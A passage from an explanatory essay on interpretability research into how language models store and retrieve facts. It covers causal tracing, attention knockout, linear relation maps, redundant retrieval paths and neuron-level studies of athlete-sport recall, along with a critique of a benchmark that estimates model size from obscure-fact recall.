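A bigger gap in the argument is that the counting bound limits only a model that is nearly full. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment showed that the amount the same network stores can vary 20-fold with its training text, so developers could in principle have raised the number of facts per parameter for years without coming near the bound. They may not have tried. One commenter on Sturgeon and Chan's post expected that training on the rarest facts wouldn't be worth the money. Using the freed parameters for code and mathematics would produce the same flat line. The trend therefore fits the division between skill and fact, but it doesn't show that models have reached their storage limit.

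### Weak points of the probes

Li discards a question if one landmark model answers it correctly and a larger one doesn't. This filter removes about 15% of candidates. Li argues that such questions tend to be ambiguous, and many surely are. But others must be facts that a smaller model happened to learn and a larger one didn't. Those facts are evidence against the claim that knowledge follows size, so discarding them raises the correlation.

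The design almost completely determines the landmarks' scores. The third landmark, for example, answers the questions in tiers 1 to 3 and misses the rest, so it scores about 3/7 whatever the questions are about. The five open landmarks must score about 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7. Their sizes (0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and roughly 1,000 billion parameters) are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so their scores fall near a straight line that rises about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. Li's line for all 93 models rises 15.9 points, and its straightness and slope depend partly on which landmarks Li chose.

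The filter does not force the other 88 models onto the line. If size were unrelated to obscure knowledge, the filter could not make a new 200-billion-parameter model beat a new 8-billion-parameter one, unless they were closely related to the landmark models. So the correlation is real, though probably weaker than 0.910 suggests. Li also left out some models that refused too often or that later training had damaged. In the set of 100 models used for the time trend, size alone gives an R² of 0.815.

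Li addresses the worry about landmarks by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line, which gives 0.907. This doesn't help much, because a landmark left out of the fit has still helped to choose the questions. SimpleQA is a better check because its makers didn't use Li's ladder, but ten models are very few. Stanford AIMS's *IKP* page now has answers to the individual questions, which makes reanalysis easier, but it lists only 1,400 questions, so the discarded ones are missing there too.

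Estimating the size of a secret model is much less reliable than showing a trend. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Li now estimates 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, down from 9.7 trillion in the April version. Sturgeon and Chan traced much of the April figure to the scoring. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but its code reset negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess wrongly more often, so the reset raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to size, which made the size estimates for high-scoring models larger. Sturgeon and Chan also judged 131 questions, or 9.4%, to be ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers share a name. With both problems fixed, they got about 1.5 trillion, but they warned readers not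 to trust that number either.

Li conceded in the comments that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions.

Refusals cause a different error, because a refusal scores the same as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5 the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The newer model therefore looks far smaller, but it may just be more cautious. If recent open models know more but also decline more often, refusals could also make the time trend look flatter than it should. Sturgeon and Chan's versions, which penalise a wrong guess but not a refusal, show no trend either, which makes this less of a concern.

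Even without refusals, a score measures only the facts a model can produce when asked, which are only some of the facts it stores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.1% when it answered at once and 77.3% when it could reason first. On Li's line, that gap corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size, although the weights hold the same number of bits in both cases. A model that can narrow a founding year to two candidates has stored 8 of Li's 9 bits but may still get no credit.

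No one can convert a score into gigabytes either. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the score grows with its logarithm, because each tier covers facts that only much larger models tend to store. The conversion would require knowing how many facts of each degree of obscurity exist, which can't be determined from 200 questions per tier.

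## The retrieval mechanism, and whether it is compact

A model's retrieval mechanism could be as short as the rule for searching a phone book, or nearly as long as the list of facts. The counting bound holds in both cases, so we need experiments on retrieval itself to tell which is true.

### From the name to the answer

Most researchers describe factual recall as a sequence of steps. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention heads in the early layers gather the parts of the name at "Jordan". The question comes after the name, so MLP layers add many of his attributes to the vector at that position, such as his sport, team and nationality. Attention also carries information about the relation from words like "plays" and "sport" to the final position. In the upper layers, heads at the final position read the vector at "Jordan" and extract "basketball".

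Much of the evidence for this account comes from two studies of older models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). In the clean run they saved every internal vector. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually made the model lose the answer. The last run kept the noise but restored one saved vector, and the effect of that vector was

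effect = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise).

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. This was a surprisingly large effect for a position in the middle of the prompt and a layer a third of the way up the network. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

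Meng and colleagues also restored vectors while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those layers matter mainly through their effect on later MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the entity and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, then tested the idea by editing facts.

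Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not how information reaches the final position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* using attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over a run of layers. In the same GPT-2 model, blocking attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the entity's attributes do.

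To see what the entity representation contains, they then converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as a model normally does with its last vector, and took the top 50 tokens. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the list from GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. This is a loose measure, since "career" counts as an attribute of Montana. But switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered the match rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

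For 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 wrote an update to the final position that ranked the correct answer first among all tokens. In the entity representation, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The heads must therefore do some selecting, because copying the most prominent attribute would usually give the wrong answer. In nearly a third of queries, however, no single layer's update ranked the answer first.

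The balance between MLPs and attention also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs helped more than restoring MLP outputs. Choe and colleagues infer that these models keep facts in attention, but that doesn't follow, because early attention also gathers the subject's name. Restoring it may bring back the information that the text is about the Space Needle, which later MLPs then use to find Seattle. Their own tests also gave conflicting results. Holding the early attention layers to their noisy outputs barely reduced the effect, while setting attention outputs to zero did a lot of damage.

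### The answer as a sum

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that several components in the language model Pythia-2.8B each make a range of answers more likely. The model favours the right answer because all of these components contribute to it. The step-by-step account, by contrast, suggests that one head finds the right attribute and delivers it.

They could measure this because the final scores are, apart from a rescaling, a sum of what every component wrote into the residual stream. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it read from, so they could also separate what it took from the name from what it took from the words of the relation. This gave them four kinds of contribution:

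- Subject heads read mainly from the name and raise attributes of the entity.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise many possible answers to that sort of question, such as a range of sports, whoever the athlete is.
- Mixed heads read from both and favour the correct answer more than relation heads do.
- MLPs at the final position raise the whole class of possible answers, without favouring the correct one.

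A head counts as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer comes from the name as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. Mixed heads fall in between.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "Chicago" and "NBA", and the relation heads add 2 to "basketball", "tennis" and "football". Basketball ends up with 4 and the others with 2. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so basketball becomes e², or about 7, times as likely as each of the others. If the heads added 4 instead of 2, it would be about 55 times as likely. Neither group of heads could answer the question alone. This agrees with the two parallel routes that Ameisen and colleagues traced in their 18-layer model.

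Subject heads also fire when the prompt doesn't ask for their attribute. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", and the model answers correctly only because the other components outweigh it. A selector is a component that picks out the requested attribute from an entity representation and works for any stored values. A subject head isn't a selector in this sense because its output depends little on the question, and the requested attribute is selected only when the outputs of all the components are added together.

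The mechanism can be described more briefly when each head serves several relations. Chughtai and colleagues found one relation head that was important for both sports and countries, and a subject head that extracted a country's currency and cities as well as its name. But another head promoted "basketball" and no other sport, which is closer to a stored value than to a general procedure. Their dataset was small and manually written, so we can't tell from it how common each case is.

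*ACE*, a study of fact editing by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), gives a further hint that different kinds of fact share retrieval machinery. It ranked GPT-J's layers by importance for eight kinds of fact, from nationalities to company founders, and attention layers 7, 26 and 27 were among the top nine every time. The paper reports that the ranking of MLP layers varies more with the kind of fact. For several kinds, however, the published MLP ranking exactly repeats the attention ranking. This looks like a copying error, so only the attention result is of much use as evidence.

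Attention heads may also store facts. Geva and colleagues checked whether a head's weights map a token of the name directly to the attribute. They found such a head in 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, and in 39% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most held hundreds each. The check is approximate because it uses the original embeddings of the name's tokens, whereas the heads' actual inputs are enriched vectors. If it is even partly right, a complete description of extraction has to list some values.

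### Extraction as a linear map

If extraction were simple, one small formula per relation might replace everything the model does between the entity representation and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried the formula

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

*s* is the entity representation at a middle layer, and the result is an estimate of the last vector before the model outputs a token. The matrix *W* describes how that last vector changes when *s* changes slightly, and *b* is an offset. They computed both from the model itself and averaged them over eight examples of the relation. The measured changes were consistently too small, so they multiplied *W* by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

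They tested 47 relations, and counted only facts that the model already got right. On entities outside the eight examples, the map predicted the model's own first token for most entities in 48% of the relations. The results varied a lot:

| Relation | Map agrees with GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93% |
| Country to capital | 84% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% |
| Person to occupation | 41% |
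| Company to chief executive | 6% at most |

The map also identifies directions that the model uses. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards to find a change to the Miles Davis vector that should produce "guitar", made that change, and ran the rest of the model. Edits like this gave the intended answer about 81% of the time, averaged over relations. So the map often shows how to change an answer even where it predicts the answer badly.

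The same maps show that lookup can succeed when extraction fails, so the entity representation contains an attribute that the model doesn't use in its answer. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asks for the capital, GPT-J nearly always answers "Oslo". Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the maps recovered it from the entity representation 54% of the time.

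The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer. This gap is serious because the linear account is weakest for facts that use a lot of storage. Choosing among 16 sports takes 4 bits, while a name takes many more.

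Even a linear map that works may contain facts. Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's output matrix as a linear memory, in which multiplying by a key returns the stored value. *W* summarises all the later layers of the model, so it could contain associations stored in those layers. At 2 bits per number, even a fairly small map of 819,200 numbers has room for the sports of 400,000 athletes. Linearity means that extraction has a simple form, but showing that the facts come from *s* requires fitting the map to some entities and testing it on others.

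### A thousand relations

One map per relation soon adds up. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so an unrestricted map has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A map may need far fewer numbers if it reads from only 100 directions in the entity representation and writes to only 100 directions in the output. Its rank is then 100, and it factors into two thin matrices with

2 × 4,096 × 100 = 819,200 numbers.

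A rank of 100 is about the right order of magnitude, since the edits by Hernandez and colleagues worked less well at ranks above 256. At that rank, a thousand relations that share no structure would take about 0.8 billion numbers to store. At 16 bits each, that is 1.6 gigabytes, not far below the 2 gigabytes of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. It is also 87% of the roughly 0.94 billion parameters that determine what GPT-J's attention heads read and write. GPT-J has only 448 heads, too few for each relation to have its own. A mechanism that large wouldn't be compact, so retrieval can be compact only if relations share structure.

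Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, looked for shared structure in the same 47 relations. As full matrices, the 47 maps have about 788 million entries. The researchers replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce any of the maps on demand. Three thin matrices reduce the entity vector, the relation vector and the output to *p*, *r* and *q* dimensions, and a three-way table determines how they combine. The size of the simpler version is

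4,096 × (p + r + q) + p × r × q.

For example, when *p* and *q* are 100 and *r* is 8, this comes to about 932,000 numbers. Networks with fewer than a million numbers outperformed both the original maps and separately trained low-rank maps.

That is a reduction of nearly 800 times, but the comparison favours the networks because Christ and colleagues trained them on the facts themselves. The original maps, which gave the right answer 41% of the time on average, came from only eight examples each. The dataset has only about 11,000 facts, and a million trained parameters could store many of them. A fairer test uses entities left out of training. On these, the network matched or beat always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger set of 79 relations, it was right 42% of the time, against 30% for guessing. The entity vectors therefore carry attributes that a shared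 linear mechanism can read for new entities, though these scores are far from full recall. Many relations had only a few dozen examples, which may partly explain the low scores.

Swapping the maps gives more convincing evidence of shared structure. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable, with scores of around 65% whichever one they used. The map for the country a city is in belongs to a similar group of country maps. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as country or gender, and that many relations use the same property. Some overlaps are less meaningful. For example, the map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "smaller" and "smallest" start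 with the same token as "small".

If that is right, the length of the description depends on the number of properties, and a new relation adds little to it only when it uses an old property. Tests on relations left out of training support this. Outside arithmetic, the network produced good maps for new relations only when they were close enough to a familiar one to use its map. After training on arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", the network handled new ones with 96% accuracy, presumably because these relations vary in a regular way.

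The size formula also gives a better estimate for a thousand relations. Suppose the same 100 reading directions and 100 writing directions served all of them, and each relation needed its own layer of the three-way table. Each relation would add 4,096 + 100 × 100 = 14,096 numbers, and the total would be about 15 million, roughly 55 times less than 0.8 billion. Nobody has shown that shared directions can serve a thousand relations. The original 47 are a reasonable start, because the network compressed their maps even though most of the maps are not interchangeable. For relations like chief executives, no linear map works, so there is not yet a map to compress.

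In principle, the extraction mechanism can be very small. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can answer questions about N entities and R relations with vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows as R log N. Each entity's embedding contains one block per relation, which holds the answer, and the MLP lets through only the block for the relation in the question. Because the MLP only selects, squaring the number of entities only about doubles its width. The facts themselves are not compressed, and they are stored in the embeddings. The construction is compact partly because every entity has its own token, which makes the answers available from the start. A real model has to build the vector for "Michael Jordan" from two tokens that it also uses for other people, and the construction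 leaves out the machinery needed to do that.

### More than one path to a fact

The evidence on how models build that vector is less encouraging. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers a name has to pass through before the model can answer. It tests Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 prompts each.

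For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the vectors at the name after a given layer and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then tried skipping layers before that point by passing one layer's output straight to a later one and filling the layers in between with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Repeating this with the longest possible skip each time produced a path from which no layer could be dropped.

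Counting the initial embedding, the average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search could continue into deeper layers, it found a different path for the same fact in 80% of Llama cases and 83% of Qwen cases. These alternative paths were longer, around ten steps, and ended on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

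The results also don't fit neatly into two steps, in which the model first assembles the name and then looks it up. If they did, a vector somewhere on the path should identify the person. Hochman and colleagues pasted vectors from each path into another prompt to see whether the model could write out the full name. This worked at some point on only 13% of the main paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen. In 44% of Llama's cases, giving the layers above only the vectors from the end of the path didn't restore the answer, because the model also needed information that had left the name's position earlier. The entity representation is a useful idea, but it isn't always complete in one place.

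Redundant paths make the description substantially longer only if they use a second procedure. A model that stores Merkel's language in two places uses more parameters, but the shortest description of its facts hardly grows, because the second copy can be described as a repeat of the first. Similarly, printing a telephone directory twice takes twice the paper, but describing the second copy takes only one more line. If the second copy lists subscribers by street, the description needs another lookup rule but no new phone numbers.

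Some evidence suggests that the alternative paths are separate procedures, not exact copies of the main paths. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one, and for about a third of prompts they found a combination that worked. Some of these combinations imply that one layer on the main path does what several layers do on the alternative path. The relations that need the longest main paths also differ from those that need the longest alternative paths. Redundancy therefore probably makes the description of the mechanism somewhat longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

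It seems unlikely that every fact has its own arbitrary path. Arbitrary paths would make the description of the mechanism much longer, because specifying any subset of 32 layers takes up to 32 bits, while a founding year takes only about 9. A list of paths could therefore be longer than the list of facts. But Llama's main paths are short, start at the bottom and skip less than one layer on average, which leaves little to specify. Facts of the same relation also tend to use similar layers. The model itself has no list of paths, since its weights and the prompt determine the route.

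It's also unclear whether the model uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that these paths may be leftovers from training. If so, an account of normal recall could omit them, but an account that also predicts what happens after damage would have to include them. The search may also have missed many paths, because it tries only one sequence of skips.

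Models that reason in text before answering have another way to retrieve facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that their reasoning on factual questions often lists related facts and seldom contains real deductions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better when given those facts than when given dummy text, even with its reasoning switched off. This adds almost nothing to the description of the retrieval mechanism, because the model runs the same machinery again with a more helpful prompt.

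The path experiments find the layers that a name must pass through, but they don't show what happens inside each layer. A layer on the path might apply a general rule to every name, or it might contain a separate entry for Angela Merkel. The path would be the same in both cases, but only a general rule would make the lookup step compact.

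## Why the lookup step resists a circuit explanation

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, what happens inside these layers when Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to a sport. They isolated the part of the model that does this but couldn't explain how it works, and they argued that an explanation of the usual kind may not exist.

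### Narrowing the search to five layers

Each prompt had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and followed an example about Tiger Woods and golf. The example showed the model what kind of answer to give without favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the study. From several thousand athletes in Wikidata, the Google DeepMind team kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The team acknowledges that some of these were probably lucky guesses. A model that picked among the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time, although the 50% threshold excludes less confident guesses.

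They then removed or simplified one part of the model after another and checked how often the rest still gave the right sport. Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| What remains of the model | Right sport |
|---|---|
| All of it | 100% |
| One attention head's linear readout replaces everything after the lookup | 98% |
| Also no text before the name, no attention from layer 2 up, MLPs only up to layer 15 | 94% |
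| The same, with MLPs only up to layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

For names of exactly two tokens, the early layers fetch one vector for the first name and another for the surname, and add them. With this last simplification, the reduced model got 86% of the two-token athletes right. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it covers fewer people.

The reduced model therefore adds two vectors, passes the sum through the MLPs of layers 2 to 6, and reads the sport off the result with a linear map. The addition and the readout are easy to describe. The difficulty is all in the five MLPs, which together have about 50,000 neurons.

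That is a lot of machinery for a small table. If we already have the list of names, the sports of 1,500 athletes take at most

1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,377 bits.

Pythia's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so each neuron has 5,120 weights and the five MLPs have about 260 million. At 2 bits per weight, the MLPs could store about 520 million bits, more than 200,000 times what the table needs, and a single neuron could store four times what the table needs.

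The 50,000 neurons in the five layers do more than store 1,500 sports facts. They also process every other name and phrase the model reads. Nanda and colleagues expect that even this fairly small model knows more than 50,000 facts, so the sports are a small sample of what the layers store. The sports facts may also need fewer neurons, since the researchers isolated the layers by stripping away the rest of the model and never tried to shrink the layers themselves until recall failed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between facts and neurons is still a problem for their investigation. With only 1,500 facts to check against 50,000 neurons, many different accounts of what the neurons do will fit the data equally well.

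### Do single neurons recognise names?

The simplest idea that the Google DeepMind team tested was single-step detokenisation, in which one layer of neurons would turn word pieces directly into a concept. The idea builds on the idealised neuron that fires only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together. One neuron per athlete would require too many neurons, so each neuron covers several. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, for example, would fire when either first name occurs with either surname. It would also fire by mistake for Tim Jordan, and it would promote facts about both men at once. But each athlete would have many such neurons, each covering a different group of people, so the right facts would add up and the errors would mostly cancel.

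If this were true, the five MLPs would each process the name independently. But when the researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLPs, the model got noticeably worse, especially when they cut connections from layer 2.

Neurons that recognise a person's name should also matter for every fact about that person. The researchers took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, disabled each neuron in turn, and measured how much this impaired the model's recall of each fact. The neurons that mattered were mostly different for each fact. Only two facts showed even a moderate correlation, the year of his NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both are years.

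Finally, the neurons that feed the attention head should be the ones that combine the two names. To test this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its parts would predict:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (everyone else),

where each term is the neuron's average response. A neuron that merely adds up evidence from the two names might respond with 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives an excess of 0. One that requires both names would respond with 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 1. By comparing the excess before and after each neuron's activation function, the team could tell whether the neuron combined the names itself or received the combination from an earlier layer. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the effect came from neurons that did the combining themselves.

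Each test has a weakness. Cutting a connection could do damage just because later layers depend on a fixed change that layer 2 always makes. The nine facts are all about one man, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on the last experiment, which involved many subjective choices. Still, all three results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, and it is very probably false.

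### Does the model scramble names first?

There is also a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step. Suppose a neuron reads the sum of two name vectors, and let z be its input before the activation function, including any constant term. Then

z(Michael Jordan) + z(Tim Duncan) = z(Michael Duncan) + z(Tim Jordan),

because both sides add up the same four names. If the neuron fires for both basketball players, the left side is positive, so it must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint and apply it to arithmetic. A neuron that reads two digits directly can't respond to exactly the pairs that sum to 5, because firing for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 forces it to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. For the same reason, no neuron can cleanly detect basketball players from the raw sum of their names.

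The hash-and-lookup hypothesis proposes that, in the missing step, the first few MLPs act on the summed names like a hash function, which scrambles its input so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The vector for Michael Jordan would then be nearly at right angles to the vector for Michael Smith. Later MLPs would match the scrambled vectors to sports. A neuron whose key is the sum of the scrambled vectors for all the baseball players would fire for them and for hardly anyone else.

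If this were right, the lookup step would itself split into a compact part, the hash, and an incompressible part, the later layers that hold the facts. A hash treats known and unknown names alike, so it contains no facts. An MLP with random weights should already hash names fairly well, and a random seed and a few lines of code are enough to describe such an MLP.

The strict version of the hashing hypothesis, in which the early layers only scramble names, failed. If it were true, a linear probe for the sport would do no better than chance until the lookup began. The researchers trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Even in layer 1, the MLPs gave stronger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, which a pure hash would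 not do.

A weaker version may still be true. The team compared the average MLP output for two known athletes with the average after swapping their surnames. If an MLP only added up the names, the two averages would be identical. In most of the five layers, they were 60% to 70% as far apart as they would be if the swapped names were unrelated to the originals. When the team randomly shuffled an MLP's weights, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. Training has therefore made these layers better at combining names in ways that go beyond adding them, but this doesn't show that it is their main function.

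The researchers also found one neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with an average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect comes from amplifying a baseball signal that earlier layers produced. But when the researchers removed that signal from its input, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83% of the time, so it seems to add something of its own. It also responds to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

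The model probably does some scrambling and some lookup in the same layers, and the early layers already carry some information about who plays what. The team found this mixed hypothesis extremely hard to falsify because almost any result is compatible with some mixture of the two, which also makes it a poor explanation.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a cleaner setting. They trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels, so the researchers knew all the data and no general rule could help the networks. The team found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia. They left the experiments out of their posts because, as they told the researcher Lawrence Chan, the results were all negative.

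### The argument that only the table remains

The Google DeepMind team concluded that the circuit explanation they were looking for might not exist. Their argument depends on the distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", is specific to one or a few inputs. A macrofeature is common to many inputs and could support generalisation. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, although it does little to predict which sport someone plays.

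They define pure memorisation as a task in which seen examples give no help with unseen ones beyond base rates. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. The argument then runs:

1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures. If it had one, a learner could use it to make better guesses about new cases, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation.
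2. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple operations on intermediate states that people can interpret.
3. During pure memorisation, any intermediate state must therefore represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or some arbitrary combination of microfeatures.
4. An arbitrary combination of microfeatures has no shorter description than a list of its values, so the only explanation left is the table itself.

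An invented example with four athletes and two neurons shows how this could look. Positive numbers count toward basketball and negative numbers toward baseball.

| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | George Brett | Aaron Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Neuron B | −1 | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| Sum | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Each neuron alone gives the wrong sport for two of the four athletes, but the sum of the two neurons is right for all four. Neuron A has no sensible label because it responds positively to one player from each sport, so we can only list its four values. The only explanation for either neuron's values is that training produced two lists that add up to the right answers.

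One can describe any neuron in any network this way if the set of possible inputs is finite. But in an image classifier, a neuron's list of responses to thousands of pictures might have a much shorter description, such as "vertical edge on the left". The shorter description exists because edges help to classify new pictures, whereas no feature helps to predict random labels for new inputs.

### How well the premises hold

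Recalling an athlete's sport isn't quite pure memorisation, because some surnames belong to only one famous athlete and a name's cultural origin may hint at a sport. A probe given only the sum of the two name vectors picks the right sport for 50% of new names, compared with 33% by chance. The team calls such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, because general rules get many cases right but the model has to store the exceptions. Other examples are English plurals and pairs of facts that predict each other.

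How much this matters depends on how much storage the rules save. If every name makes the right sport 50% likely and each of the other two 25% likely, storing each athlete's sport takes 1.5 bits instead of 1.58, a saving of about 5%. If a quarter of the names reveal the sport and the rest reveal nothing, accuracy is also 50%, but the saving is 25%. In both cases, at least three-quarters of the table still has to be memorised, so the argument is roughly right about sports. It would be much weaker for English plurals, where adding "s" gives the right answer for most nouns.

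The claim about intermediate states needs more qualification. "Plays basketball" is a macrofeature that many athletes share, and it is relevant to which sport they play. Nanda and colleagues exclude it because it only becomes available after the lookup. But in Pythia the lookup has no sharp end. The sport becomes gradually easier to read over five layers, so the states in between represent something meaningful, a provisional answer. The baseball neuron fits this account because it strengthens an answer that is already forming. The team allows for such noisy versions of the answer, which show how far the lookup has progressed but not how the model got from "Tim" and "Duncan" to basketball.

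Microfeatures can be perfectly interpretable. A network with one neuron for each athlete would be easy to read, however many neurons it had. Its intermediate state would identify the athlete, which explains more than a table of sports does because the same neuron could also be used to look up the athlete's team and birthplace. Nanda and colleagues recognise this possibility but consider it too inefficient for a model to use, and there is no strong reason to expect training to produce a readable solution rather than a dense one.

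The failure to find structure is weaker evidence than the argument from memorisation. The researchers say that their hypotheses were specific and reflected Nanda's own intuitions, and that there are many alternatives. For instance, each neuron might provide a weak, independent signal about the answer, with the network combining these signals in something like a vote. The researchers doubt that anyone could search such hypotheses efficiently, because ruling one out leaves similar ones possible.

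Newer tools may do better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weights into simple pieces, so that any input needs only a few of them. The method checks that the model behaves the same when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to remove. A piece can combine parts of many neurons, so the method could in principle find structure that tests on single neurons miss. Hand-built networks are another reason for caution. Dugan and colleagues, and more recently Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *MLPs are Hebbians*, used short recipes to construct MLPs that store long tables of arbitrary facts, with capacity that grows at close to the best possible rate.

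The argument therefore works for the stored content but not for the retrieval mechanism. If nothing about Tim Duncan's name implies basketball, no analysis of the weights will reveal why the two go together, except that they appeared together in the training text. But neither the argument nor the failed experiments rule out a short account of how the model organises thousands of such pairs. Nanda and colleagues would leave the lookup as a black box.

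### Neurons for single entities

More recent work suggests that some models do have a neuron for certain well-known entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for these neurons, which they call entity cells after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. The parallelogram constraint doesn't rule out such neurons, because a neuron that fires for only one pair of names doesn't have to fire for any other.

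They took 200 popular entities, including people, places and films, and gave the model Qwen2.5-7B short phrases about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded every MLP neuron and standardised its activation against 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across the phrases),

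which favours neurons that respond strongly to the entity whatever the phrase is about. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

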